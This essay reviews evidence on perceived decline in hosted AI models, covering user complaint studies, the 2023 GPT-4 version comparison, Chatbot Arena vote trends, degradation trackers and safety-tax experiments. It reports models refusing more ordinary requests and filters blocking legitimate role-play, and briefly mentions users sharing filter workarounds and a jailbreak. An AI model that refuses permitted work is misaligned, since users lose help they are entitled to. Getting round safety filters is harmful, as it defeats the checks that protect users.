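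In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) followed the same hashtag for longer and in 38 languages, collecting 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026. A language model sorted the 57,419 posts that were clear enough to classify. Of these, 15.3% were mainly about how OpenAI had responded and whether users could trust it, and 7.9% were about changes OpenAI had made to the model's configuration, including rerouting and safety mechanisms. The posts about configuration changes often described a model that had become more rigid or less capable. Some users in this sample did connect safety measures with worse answers.

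Only 2.3% of the posts were mainly about alternatives, such as moving to another company's model. Lai also found few posts about leaving. This is weak evidence that few people left, because users who were content after switching would have had little reason to keep posting under #Keep4o.

### Complaints about performance and about restrictions

The available figures only partly show what share of all complaints concern restrictions. Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy AI*, collected 4,438 Reddit posts and 48,797 comments about seven chatbots, written between November 2022 and June 2025. They used a language model to sort the problems that users reported into the seven categories of a risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The model chose the same category as the researchers for 87% of the 200 entries they had coded themselves.

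"Valid and Reliable", which covers wrong, inconsistent or misdirected answers, accounted for 58.4% of the reported problems. "Accountable and Transparent" came next with 16.4%, and "Safe" had 6.4%. None of the seven categories is for refusals. "Safe" covers harm to users, including inappropriate content and failures to moderate it, so its low figure does not mean that few people complained of too much moderation. The framework also has no category for beliefs about causes, so a developer's complaint that a safety filter had caused a wrong answer could well have ended up under "Valid and Reliable".

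Sorting complaints into categories can leave out part of what users are saying. One user described an updated chatbot as a friend "being slowly lobotomized". The researchers filed this under "Safe" as a case of emotional over-reliance and treated the user's distress as the harm. The category does not record the user's claim about what the company had done to the model.

### Six explanations and the motives behind them

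Finding out what users think caused a decline requires reading individual posts. The examples below show that people hold each of six theories, but not how many do. Two of the theories, a secret model swap and a flag on the user's account, cover how the provider might weaken a model but explain little about why, so posters often combine them with one of the other four.

Cost cutting is the oldest of the six and perhaps the most common. In 2023, users of OpenAI's forum complained that GPT-4 was losing track of information and misunderstanding questions. The Hindu reported that Peter Yang, a product lead at the games company Roblox, suggested on Twitter that OpenAI may have made the model worse to save money. A business customer made the same case at length in *The Technical Collapse of ChatGPT*, a post on OpenAI's forum that seems to date from mid-2025. The customer said OpenAI had switched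 to smaller models, reused stored answers to similar questions, stitched replies together from retrieved summaries and favoured safe, wordy replies over doing the task.

The post is fluent and technically informed, but all its evidence comes from the model's answers. For example, the customer inferred that the service was returning stored answers because the same wrong answer appeared again after a correction. A model that keeps making the same mistake would produce that too. The customer was nonetheless preparing to move the company's account to another provider within a month.

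In a related theory, the provider is short of computing power and diverts it elsewhere. Axios reported one version in April 2026, when users linked weaker answers from Claude to Anthropic's tests of Mythos. In another version, the provider weakens a model whenever demand is high. An OpenAI employee has publicly denied that the company does this, while acknowledging that it often adjusts its products. Some users find rationing reasonable. In *What happened with ChatGPT 4 downgrade*, a 2025 thread on OpenAI's forum, one user asked whether jokes and LinkedIn posts should really get the same computing power as cancer research.

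Other users blame safety measures. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, one Reddit user wrote, in Rahimzadeh and colleagues' paraphrase, that new safety updates were blocking conversations they had been having safely for months. That complaint is about refusals, which users can see. *From the once-almighty GPT-4o, o1, and o3 mini/high to today’s o3/o4 mini*, a forum post from 2025 or later, describes a general decline and lists four possible causes: "stronger safety layers", cost cutting, hurried releases with too little testing, and unannounced changes of model. On safety, the poster suspected that long hidden instructions for handling images were overriding the user's own. Since the poster suspected three other causes as well, they may not have been very committed to the one about safety.

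The theory that providers want to push people into paying more is usually about usage limits. Around the release of Claude 4 in May 2025, a user accused Anthropic of restricting its Pro subscribers to promote the more expensive Max plan. This motive is plausible for limits, since people who reach a limit can pay to raise it. It explains weaker answers less well, because a dissatisfied customer might just as easily switch to a competitor.

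Some users suspect a secret swap, in which a cheaper model answers under the old name. In *Did OpenAI secretly downgrade our models while everyone was leaving?*, apparently from late 2024 or early 2025, a subscriber claimed that OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o with the smaller GPT-4o-mini. The poster said that answers had become superficial and a tool for running code had disappeared, and found it suspicious that these changes came just after several researchers had left the company. A developer on Hacker News had much better evidence of a swap in 2026, when they found an older model's name in Codex's logs.

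Theories about a flag on the user's own account seem to be rare in these threads. The nearest example, *Is anyone else's GPT-4o and o1 suddenly acting... dumb?*, from the same period, lists three possibilities: "My account is bugged", OpenAI had quietly downgraded the models, or the poster was imagining things. The first is only a partial match, because a bug is not a penalty. A penalty is plausible, since OpenAI does restrict organisations after repeated cybersecurity flags. But a user with a flagged account would probably find that others did not share the problem, so the complaint would be less likely to grow into a long thread.

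Some of the most informative complaints come from developers who don't speculate about motive. On 1 June 2026, a team working on firmware and other software wrote in *Perceived Drop in GPT-5 Quality Over the Last Few Weeks* (2026) that GPT-5.5, which they ran at a very high reasoning effort, had deteriorated over about a week. They had noticed faster replies and much higher context usage (the amount of text the model takes in) across several projects, and were throwing away most of what it produced. Developers can measure response times and context usage, and providers can check them, unlike a loss of "depth". Another developer in the thread, who had also been using GPT-5.5, had seen no drop and asked for examples.

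### "Lobotomised" companions

Most people use Character.AI to write stories and act out scenes, often romantic ones, with characters that other users have created, rather than as developers. On 28 April 2026 the company announced a new default model for free accounts, PipSqueak 2, and retired several older models (PiunikaWeb, 2026). Users complained of repetition, melodrama, poor memory and replies that only paraphrased what they had written. The person who told 404 Media that the new model felt "lobotomized" also found that it narrated the action but took little part in the dialogue.

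When developers say a model has gotten worse, they usually mean that it now fails at tasks it could do before. Character.AI's users mean that a character has lost its personality or its initiative. They can't show this with a failing test, and a model could become better at following instructions while becoming a duller companion. The two groups also disagree with their providers about different things. Character.AI had announced the new model, so its users could say they disliked it without having to prove that anything had changed.

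Character.AI users have a folk theory about safety measures that predates PipSqueak 2. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (Kieserman, Mai et al., 2026) analysed 2,078 Reddit posts by these users, the latest from 2024. Users generally believed that heavier filtering had made the chatbots less creative and worse overall. One wrote that a favourite, once-adventurous character had become passive and forgetful. *Technically Love* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about romance with AI, likewise found that discontent often followed a perceived tightening of the filters on Character.AI or Replika, a similar app.

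This is partly true, because the filters sometimes stopped a reply halfway through, which ruins a scene however good the model is. The forgetfulness probably has another cause. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people on Character.AI, attributes memory loss in long role-plays to the limit on how much text the model can take in at once. The young people also complained that filters blocked legitimate play, and one 13-year-old wanted to punch more characters before getting a warning. A user who sees the filter interrupt a scene and the character forget earlier events might naturally blame the filter for both.

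Kieserman and colleagues found Character.AI users who disliked the filters asking for and sharing ways to get round them, and congratulating one another on the results. These users wanted content that the filter was meant to block, so their posts are not evidence that developers who believe safety measures have made a model write worse code also try to bypass those measures.

### Loud voices and copied complaints

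Ten accounts wrote 28% of the #Keep4o protest posts that Lai studied, while more than half of the 381 accounts posted only once. Wu's larger collection averaged almost ten posts per account. Rahimzadeh and colleagues caution that Reddit's AI forums probably attract technically engaged early adopters, and that some posts may be AI-generated. They did not identify which posters were developers.

Complaints also spread by imitation. The two threads about GPT-4o and o1 on OpenAI's forum have nearly the same text. In both, the poster says that GPT-4o resembles a "mini" version, the code tool has vanished, and o1 can no longer reason, though the poster still pays $20 a month. Both threads also invite readers to try a complex problem as a "quick test". Either one person posted twice or somebody copied the post, so a researcher who treated the threads as independent reports could be counting one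 person twice. The post that lists four possible causes cites "OpenAI Community threads and customer reports" as its sources, so its evidence includes earlier complaints on the forum.

The "quick test" helps spread the belief that a model has got worse. Some readers who try it will get a bad answer by chance and reply that they have noticed the same thing. The number of replies that agree therefore depends on how many people read the thread, as well as on the model.

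A serving fault that affects many users at once will also produce many similar posts in a few days, as happened with Claude in late August 2025. Telling these posts apart from copied complaints requires information from outside the forum, such as an incident report or repeated tests. Rahimzadeh and colleagues were able to compare the posts they studied with Anthropic's incident page for that episode, but their data end in December 2025, before the Claude Code complaints of spring 2026 and the June thread about GPT-5.5. The only evidence on those disputes so far is scattered posts and unchecked claims, such as a Reddit claim from 1 May 2026 that Google had silently compressed Gemini 3.1. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) lists that claim as unverified.

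## Blind votes and repeated tests of model quality

When a developer thinks a model has got worse, the model's answers or the developer's expectations could have changed. Forum posts can't show which, but researchers can find out by putting the same questions to two versions of a model and scoring the answers by a fixed rule, or by keeping the models fixed and checking whether people's judgments change anyway.

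### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

By the summer of 2023, many ChatGPT users were convinced that GPT-4 had gotten worse. OpenAI's API still offered the model's March and June 2023 versions, so Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) could give both the same questions in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* The table shows GPT-4's results from the revised edition of their paper, which has more tasks than the first.

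| Task | March | June | Likely reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling prime from composite numbers (1,000 questions) | 84.0% | 51.1% | June version skipped the working |
| Counting "happy" numbers in a range (500) | 83.6% | 35.2% | June version skipped the working |
| Answering sensitive questions directly (100) | 21.0% | 5.0% | More refusals |
| Answering opinion-poll questions (1,506) | 97.6% | 22.1% | More refusals |
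| Writing code that runs exactly as returned (50) | 52.0% | 10.0% | June version added formatting marks |
| Looking up facts through a search program | 1.2% | 37.8% | March version broke the program's required format |
| US medical licensing questions | 86.6% | 82.4% | Unclear |
| Visual puzzles (467) | about 25% | 27.4% | Unclear |

A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. For example, 13 becomes 1 + 9 = 10, which becomes 1 + 0 = 1. On both mathematical tasks, the prompt told the model to think step by step. The March version wrote out its working, but the June version gave only an answer, and the average reply about prime numbers fell from 638 characters to 4. Without the instruction, the March version counted happy numbers correctly only 27% of the time and the June version 32%. Nearly all of the March version's advantage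 on that task therefore came from writing out the steps.

Narayanan and Kapoor's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023) replied to the first edition within days. It argued mainly that a model's capability differs from its behaviour. A model acquires its capabilities in pre-training, which takes months and which providers never repeat for the same model. Providers then regularly fine-tune the model, which is much cheaper and affects which capabilities it displays for a given prompt. Users should therefore expect a model's behaviour to change considerably while its capabilities stay much the same, and Narayanan and Kapoor found nothing in the paper that contradicted this.

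Narayanan and Kapoor also found a flaw in each of the two tasks on which GPT-4 had apparently declined. The first edition's mathematical test asked about 500 numbers, all of them prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100% and one that always answered "composite" would have scored 0%. When they tried 500 composite numbers, the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". Neither version did the divisions, though the March version listed the factors it needed to check before announcing a result.

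Chen and colleagues added 500 composite numbers in the revised edition. Judging by their figures, the June version recognised 499 of the 500 composites but only 12 of the 500 primes, so it would have scored 2% on a test of primes alone and almost 100% on a test of composites alone. The March version scored 84% on the mixed test, which doesn't fit the claim that it merely guessed "prime". The discrepancy probably arose because Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded any number with a factor below 30, whereas many of the added composites were even or ended in 5. The March version could recognise these easy cases, a skill the June version did not use.

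For the coding task, the researchers submitted each answer exactly as the model returned it to LeetCode, a website of programming exercises, and recorded whether it ran and passed the tests. The June version was worse than the March version at following the instruction to return only code. It usually put formatting marks around its code, which help a person reading it in a chat window but stop it from running. Once the researchers removed any text that wasn't code, the June version passed 70% of the tasks and the March version 52%.

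Formatting also accounts for the largest improvement in the table. The March version had found some of the right facts but gave them in a form that the search program couldn't read. In a separate test of following instructions, success at answering "yes" or "no" in square brackets fell from 99.5% for the March version to 0.5% for the June version, because the June version kept capitalising the first letter.

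Narayanan and Kapoor were right that these tests do not show a loss of ability. But a product that fed GPT-4's code straight into another program was broken in June, regardless of what the model could still do. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the remaining ability is little comfort to a frustrated user who needs a new prompt to get at it. Willison, a software developer, also doubted that GPT-4 had declined and thought people were noticing more of its flaws as the novelty wore off. Even so, Willison (2023) wrote that "the lack of release notes and transparency may be the biggest story here".

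Users who said GPT-4 had become stricter were right, at least about questions like the ones in the table. The June version also resisted a popular jailbreak better, answering 31% of the sensitive questions when the researchers used it, compared with 78% for the March version. Chen and colleagues thought OpenAI had probably added a stronger safety layer. The same update brought more refusals and worse arithmetic. The study did not test whether the first caused the second, though a user might easily conclude that it did.

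The study also did not test the theory that OpenAI was weakening GPT-4 to save money. OpenAI had denied this, and believers took the denial as gaslighting. The study then seemed to prove them right, although Zaharia confirmed that he and his co-authors were not suggesting deliberate degradation. Zou told Scientific American, in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, that it was very difficult to tell in general whether either model was getting better or worse.

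Comparing two dated versions of a model can't reveal changes made behind a name that stays the same. Kirgis and colleagues tested for such changes in 2026 by querying ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, through one undated API name. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), they found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. The same paper criticises such studies, including the 2023 study by Chen and colleagues, for not stating how small a change they could have detected. Chen and colleagues did measure chance variation in one task. Between March and June, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers to the opinion questions changed, but only 2.8% or 7.0% changed when they ran the same version twice.

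### Unchanged models, harsher votes

Willison's suspicion that the users had changed was hard to test in 2023, because a test requires people to judge the same models repeatedly without knowing which they are. A public website called Chatbot Arena happened to collect such judgements. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two anonymous models side by side, and then votes for one, calls it a tie, or presses a button marked "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

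*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, a November 2026 study by Chen, Zheng and Zhu, uses 1,260,967 of these votes, cast from May 2023 to August 2024. The researchers kept only votes on pairs of frozen models: 33 dated versions from providers and 73 open-weight models. They excluded 23 names that could have referred to changing models. They followed each of the 2,231 pairs over time so that better or worse models joining the site could not affect the result.

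On average, 17.1% of the votes on these pairs were "both are bad". For the same pair, that share rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, with a standard error of 0.18. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in each of two periods, May to October 2023 and February to August 2024. Between those periods, the share rose in all fourteen pairs, and from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

The extra "both are bad" votes replaced votes for one of the two answers, while ties stayed about as common. Voters who chose an answer still preferred the same models. In 2024, which accounts for 92% of the votes, the stronger model's share of these choices showed no trend, even as "both are bad" rose by about 14 points. The ranking was less steady in 2023. The stronger model's share fell by as much as 9.4 points in the early months, when there were few votes on a small set of old models, and only partly recovered later.

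Chen, Zheng and Zhu explain the pattern with a threshold, the lowest quality each voter will accept. If neither answer reaches it, the voter rejects both. Otherwise, the voter picks the better one. Suppose a voter thinks one answer is worth 6 out of 10 and the other 7, and accepts anything worth at least 6.5. The voter picks the second answer. A few months later, after using better models, the same voter expects at least 7.5 and votes "both are bad", even though the answers are as good as they were and the voter would still choose the second over the first.

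Closer scrutiny could have the same effect. If the voter learns to spot a kind of error they used to miss, they might mark the second answer down from 7 to 6.4, which fails even the old threshold of 6.5. The researchers can't tell from the votes which of the two happened, and they count both as becoming pickier.

A developer with a single coding assistant judges quality as these voters do, but without a second answer for comparison. If the developer's threshold for acceptable work rises from 6.5 to 7.5, an assistant whose work still rates 7 becomes unacceptable, and nothing on the screen shows that only the threshold has changed. Running last year's model on the same task would show this, but few people do that with a tool they have just lost faith in.

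### Prompts, servers and the pool of voters

Several other things could have made the votes harsher, including people asking harder questions. The public data omit the text of the requests but record their language, their length, whether they involved code or mathematics, and seven tags for difficulty. Adjusting for language and the tags reduced the trend only slightly, from 1.71 to 1.63 points a month. The trend was 1.30 among easy English requests with no follow-up. It was 1.61 among requests marked as ones that visitors sent very often, but there were so few of these votes that the result could be chance.

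The tags are fairly crude, and people who have learned what models can do may well make harder requests that still get the same tag. This weakens the claim that voters became pickier. It matters less for the question of whether models get worse, because a developer who gives an unchanged assistant harder work will also see it fail more often.

Providers could also have changed how they ran the dated versions, for instance by compressing them. "Both are bad" votes rose by 1.41 points a month for pairs of dated OpenAI and Anthropic models, and by 2.12 for pairs of open-weight models. If providers had been quietly saving money on their own models, the rise would probably have been steeper for those. The researchers also checked whether the length of each model's answers had changed, as it often would with a new system prompt or output limit. Only 8 of the 40 models had a stable length. For pairs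 of those models, "both are bad" votes rose more slowly, by 1.16 points a month, so changes in how providers ran the models may have contributed to the rise.

The site's operators also edited the voting page 56 times, including eleven large edits. The trend was 2.61 points a month within the periods between large edits, and 1.03 within the periods between consecutive edits of any size. It is therefore fairly certain that there was a rise, but its exact size is unclear. Part of the overall rise also comes from the last week of the data, when traffic and rejections both jumped. Without that week, the trend was 1.56 points a month.

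Finally, later visitors may have been more sceptical than the early enthusiasts. But the researchers followed 24,508 voters for at least a month, and those voters' own rejections of the same pairs rose by 1.90 points a month. Among a much smaller group who judged the same pair again more than a month later, the rise was 2.30. Each "voter" is an internet address, which may cover a household or an office, so some of these comparisons involve different people.

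Newcomers also arrived with higher standards. People were 1.25 points more likely to reject both answers from the same pair for each month later that they first voted. Newcomers had no earlier votes on the site, so they must have formed their expectations elsewhere, perhaps by using newer models. These expectations seem to build up slowly, since seeing a strong model in one comparison did not make voters harsher in the next.

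Rejections also increased significantly for 17 of the 18 models with the most data, so anyone who tracked each model separately would have concluded that 17 models had got worse. For each model, the researchers then estimated the monthly change in how harshly people voted, using only pairs that did not include that model, and subtracted it from the votes on pairs that did. The average trend fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19, which is hard to explain if many providers had separately decided to weaken their models.

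Meanwhile, the models on the site had improved a lot. A typical model from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against one from May 2023, counting a tie as half a win. Yet voters rejected both answers in 20.6% of comparisons in August 2024, slightly more than the 19.4% in May 2023, so their standards had risen about as fast as the models had improved.

The votes end in August 2024, before most developers handed whole tasks to coding agents, and we don't know whether standards kept rising at the same rate. Arena's visitors are also people who enjoy comparing chatbots. A developer can judge code partly by whether it passes its tests, and that standard doesn't change with experience, although developers may take on harder projects as they come to trust the tool. An average over a million votes also can't show that any particular complaint was mistaken. Anthropic's servers had a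 fault in late August 2025, when users' expectations were presumably still rising.

### A test for small declines

Providers regularly look for cheaper ways to run a model, and some of these, such as numerical compression, can make its answers worse. At Amazon, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues designed a test for such damage, which they describe in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (2026). It is based on a method that the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947. They give the original and altered models the same questions and discard those that both got right or both got wrong. Among the rest, they count the questions that only the original got right. If the alteration did no harm, each remaining question is equally likely to have been answered correctly by either model, so the count should behave like the number of heads in a series of coin tosses.

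One of their cases was a version of the 8-billion-parameter open-weight model Llama 3.1 that used 8-bit numbers for some of its working memory. On 25,282 questions, its accuracy fell from 42.4% to 41.7%. The published percentages imply that about 2,280 questions changed result, roughly 1,240 from right to wrong and 1,040 from wrong to right. Tossing a fair coin 2,280 times would produce a split that lopsided only about twice in 100,000 attempts, so the loss of accuracy was almost certainly real.

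Comparing the two overall scores would have missed the drop. People who compare benchmark scores often treat them as if they came from separate sets of questions, which makes the uncertainty look about twice as large as it is. They may also ignore any drop below a certain threshold. With a threshold of two percentage points, they would have accepted every altered version of the larger Llama model that the researchers judged worse, except one with a severe fault. Most benchmarks are also too small to detect a drop of 0.3 points, which is only one or two extra mistakes on a test of 500 questions.

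Kübler and colleagues report that their test can detect a drop of 0.3 points, but this is the weakest of the results they highlight. They combined the benchmarks in three ways and counted a model as worse if any of the three reached the usual 5% significance level. For the 0.3-point drop, one of the three did not. Their evidence for drops of 0.6 points or more is much stronger.

They also found that a model's results can change without any loss of quality. When they reran the unaltered model with the same command, the result changed on 1.3% of the questions, and moving it to different hardware or software changed up to 2.8%, though the overall scores barely moved. They had set the model to choose its most likely word every time, so in theory its answers should have been identical. But computers round numbers as they add them, and adding them in a different order can give a slightly different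 total, which is sometimes enough to change the model's answer. A developer who resends an old request and gets a new mistake may be seeing only this rounding effect.

Only some of the compressed models did worse. Versions of the small Llama model with most of their arithmetic in 8 bits did about as well as the original, while a version with 4-bit weights lost 1.7 points. The 4-bit version of the larger model fell from 57% to 18%. The researchers suspect a bug in the serving software, because the same compressed model did far better in another program. A user who blamed compression for those answers would probably have been wrong about the cause, even though the operator had in fact compressed the model.

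A loss of 1.7 points is about one extra wrong answer in 58, which nobody could notice from daily use. If developers are noticing compression, either the provider has compressed the model much more heavily or small errors accumulate over many steps of a coding task, an effect these benchmarks don't measure. The test also requires the original model's result on every question, which few outsiders have for a hosted model.

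### Public trackers

Some developers now test models every day and publish the results. The best-known tracker, run by a group called MarginLab, gives Claude Code 50 tasks a day from SWE-Bench-Pro, a set of realistic programming tasks, and records how many it completes. According to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, a single day's result has to change by 13.8 percentage points before the tracker counts it as significant. The threshold falls to 4.8 points for a week's 350 tasks and to 2.3 points for 1,400 tasks.

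In January 2026 the tracker showed a significant drop of about 4 points over the previous month, and hundreds of developers discussed it on Hacker News. One of the creators of SWE-bench, the benchmark that SWE-Bench-Pro builds on, wrote that running 50 tasks once a day was too little and that he would have run 300 tasks five or ten times a day. Another commenter noticed that the tracker seemed to allow for chance in the earlier result but not in the new one, which makes false alarms more likely.

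Some arithmetic supports the critics. With a pass rate near one half, a drop of 4 points needs about 1,200 runs before the change and another 1,200 after it to be statistically significant at the usual level. The tracker's graph covered only three weeks, or about 1,100 runs. If we split those in half, the standard error of the difference is about 3 points, so a 4-point drop could easily be chance. The tracker could have detected smaller drops with the same number of runs by comparing results task by task, as Kübler and colleagues do, provided it used the same tasks each time.

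A member of the Claude Code team then replied that the company had introduced a fault on 26 January in the harness, the program that gives the model its tools and instructions, and removed it on the 28th. The fault was real, but the tracker's alarm may still have been mostly noise, because three bad days could lower a three-week average by 4 points only if the pass rate on those days was almost 30 points below normal. Many readers presumably took the reply as proof that the tracker worked.

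Frequent checking also produces false alarms. A test at the 5% level gives one about once in 20 tries, so a daily tracker will raise one or two a month even if the model doesn't change. Brown's *I tracked Claude Code and Codex pass-rates for 95 days* plots each day's pass rate with a 90% confidence interval, a range that should contain the true rate nine times in ten. Over 95 days, the interval will miss the true rate on about nine or ten days for each product. Someone who posts only those days can make a steady product look erratic.

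Trackers that run a coding assistant test the whole product, including its harness and system prompt. This is a sensible way to check whether the product works, but it can't show that a provider has weakened the model itself. *Terminal Bench leaderboard rankings* compares scores for the same models in different harnesses and finds gaps of 4 to 22 points. A fallback to another model can also confuse the results. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that when Claude Code handed some of Fable 5's requests to Opus 4.8, it recorded the switch in a separate log entry, so a tester who didn't look there could have scored the wrong model.

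One run a day also can't test the common belief that models get worse at busy times. A developer in the Hacker News thread thought Claude Code and Codex both got worse in the European afternoon, when Americans start work, and often gave up on them until the next morning. The developer added that the cause might just be their own tiredness by then. To find out, someone would have to run the same tasks at several times of day and have a program score the results.

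Claims that a model has got worse are least reliable when they compare results from different tests. In April 2026 the makers of the BridgeBench benchmark announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had been "nerfed", because its accuracy had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3%. According to Blockport's *BridgeBench Claim Claude Opus 4.6 ‘Nerfed’ Criticized*, the computer scientist Paul Calcraft pointed out that the first score came from six tasks and the second from 30. On the six tasks that both runs included, the model did about as well as before. The post still set off a wide debate about whether companies secretly downgrade the models people pay for, as Okoth (2026) describes in *Viral BridgeBench Post Claims Claude Opus 4.6 Was ‘Nerfed’*.

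Despite their faults, trackers apply the same standard each day, which users do not. In the thread on frontpage, a developer who runs a consumer product on language models wrote that heavy users always think the model is declining, even when every statistic shows otherwise. Several times the developer had announced an improvement that had not gone live, and users immediately wrote in to praise the return of the missing quality. But the developer had also broken the product by accident, and real faults took longer to find because the reports about them looked just like all the other complaints.

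A tracker could deal with some of these problems by running a frozen open-weight model on its own machine and giving it the same tasks as the hosted model. If both models' scores fell together, the likely cause would be the tasks or the testing software. If only the hosted model's score fell, and by more than chance would explain, that would suggest a change on the provider's side.

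## Tests of whether safety training makes models less able

A tracker can show that a hosted model's score fell, but not that a safety measure caused it. To test the claim that safety measures "lobotomised" a model, researchers need two copies that differ only in safety training. Outsiders can't get such a pair for a hosted model, so nearly all the experiments use open-weight models.

### Unicorns and calibration in 2023

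One early source of the belief that safety training makes models less able was Sébastien Bubeck, then a researcher at Microsoft, who had access to GPT-4 before its release. He repeatedly asked the model to draw a unicorn in TikZ code, a language for diagrams. In a talk at MIT in March 2023, he said that the drawings improved as OpenAI kept training the model, then got worse once OpenAI began training it for safety. Few people outside OpenAI could have made that comparison, but it rests on one task and a few drawings, and his audience couldn't know what else had changed between drawings.

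OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report, published in March 2023, showed that the model became less well calibrated after the training that turned it into an assistant. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers it gives a probability of 80% are right about 80% of the time. On a set of multiple-choice questions, the average gap between GPT-4's confidence and accuracy rose from under 1 percentage point before this training to about 7 points after it. The training taught GPT-4 to follow instructions as well as to behave safely, so the safety part may not have caused the change. GPT-4's average score on multiple-choice exams barely changed, from 73.7% before the training to 74.0% after it.

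Both observations are now history. They concern a single model from 2023, and training methods have changed a great deal since.

### Measuring the alignment tax

Researchers call the loss of ability from alignment training an alignment tax, or a safety tax when the training is specifically about safety. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) credits the first study of it to Askell and colleagues in 2021. To measure the tax, researchers score a model on tasks unrelated to safety, such as mathematics, before and after safety training.

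*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines the tax as max(J₀ − J₁, 0), where J₀ is the average score before safety training and J₁ is the average score after it. A model whose score falls from 65 to 61 has a tax of 4, while one whose score rises from 65 to 66 has a tax of 0. Because the formula counts every gain as zero, averaging the tax over many tests would give a positive result even if the scores had only fluctuated by chance.

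A fair comparison also has to account for how safe the model became. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) therefore defines the tax as the ability a model loses in reaching a fixed level of safety. Otherwise, a method that hardly changed the model would look good because the model lost little ability.

### Reasoning models that lost ability

*Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest losses in ability. The paper studies reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. Its main model, s1.1-32B, is open-weight and had already been trained to reason by other researchers. Huang and colleagues trained it on 1,000 safety examples, with five passes through the set. In one version, each harmful question came with a short, fixed piece of reasoning and a flat refusal. The other version used examples from a dataset called SafeChain, in which the reasoning was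 long and specific to the question.

| Version of the model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| With short refusals added | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| With SafeChain added | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |

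AIME and MATH-500 test mathematics, and GPQA tests graduate-level science. The last column shows the share of 1,000 harmful questions that the model answered harmfully. The short refusals made the model much safer but lowered its scores by more than reasoning training had raised them. A loss of 31 points on more than 700 questions is too large to be due to chance.

SafeChain lowered the score by only 7 points, but the model still gave harmful answers to almost a third of the harmful questions. The two results therefore don't show how much each dataset would reduce ability at the same level of safety. With another reasoning model, LIMO, SafeChain lowered the GPQA score by 8 points and made the model no safer.

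Huang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off seemed unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training. But their training on short refusals took about ten minutes, and they did not try to protect the model's other abilities. Later experiments included measures to protect those abilities, and most showed much smaller losses.

### Why other experiments found little cost

The results differ partly because some training changes more of the model than other training does. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, trained three smaller reasoning models on the same short refusals. Ordinary fine-tuning, which can alter every weight, again made the models safer and less able. They also tried low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. In its smallest form, the correction to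 a table of weights is one column of numbers multiplied by one row. A 5,000 by 5,000 table has 25 million weights, but its correction has only 10,000 adjustable numbers.

With this small correction, the models became about as safe as with ordinary fine-tuning and stayed close to their original scores in mathematics, science and coding. Xue and Mirzasoleiman think refusal depends on only a few directions of change in the weights, while ordinary fine-tuning disturbs many others that matter for reasoning. If so, the short refusals were not harmful in themselves. However, the method did not work on a model whose main ability was following instructions, and the safety tests did not include jailbreaks.

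Another reason is the other material included in safety training. Sun and colleagues added mathematics and coding problems. At each step, they calculated one change to the weights that would improve safety and another that would improve reasoning. Where the two conflicted, they removed the conflicting part of the safety change. For example, if the safety change would raise one weight by 3 and lower a second by 1, and the reasoning change would raise the second, the method keeps the increase of 3 and drops the decrease of 1.

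On five tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge, the average score of their 7-billion-parameter model fell from 65.5% to 64.8%, while their smaller and larger models improved slightly. The paper's abstract says that the method effectively eliminates the safety tax, but the 7-billion model's score on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, fell from 39.8% to 33.7%. That drop is only about ten problems and could be chance, but all seven safety-trained versions of this model in the study did worse than the original on the same test, which suggests that safety training did weaken its coding. The extra practice in mathematics and coding could also have hidden some of the damage from the safety examples.

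Researchers can also discard model versions that lose too much ability. In *ReSI*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave four current open-weight models further safety training and rejected any version that had become clearly worse at following instructions or at answering harmless requests. Three of the four final models did better on GPQA than before, but Ministral lost 5 points, or about ten questions. Zheng and colleagues ran each test only once, but chance is an unlikely explanation because two other methods of safety training also lowered Ministral's score on every ability test they used.

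The training method mattered as much as the model. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gained 1 point on GPQA with the researchers' own training but lost 6 with another method, MAGIC. All four final models also did slightly worse on IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys precise instructions such as a word limit. The share of prompts in which they followed every instruction fell by 1.3 to 3.3 percentage points. People who complain that a model has stopped following instructions are describing the same kind of change, but a loss this small would be very hard to notice in daily work.

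*SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026) also reports minimal losses on five ability benchmarks after training on 100 harmful examples and adjusting only the parts of an answer that bear on safety. Surveys have also become more cautious. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defined the safety tax as an inevitable loss, but *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that a loss is unavoidable, and the newer experiments support that advice.

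Providers have more data than these researchers and can test many versions before a release, so a commercial model is very unlikely to lose 31 points. A loss of one or two points is quite possible, and outsiders could not trace it to safety training.

### Able but unwilling

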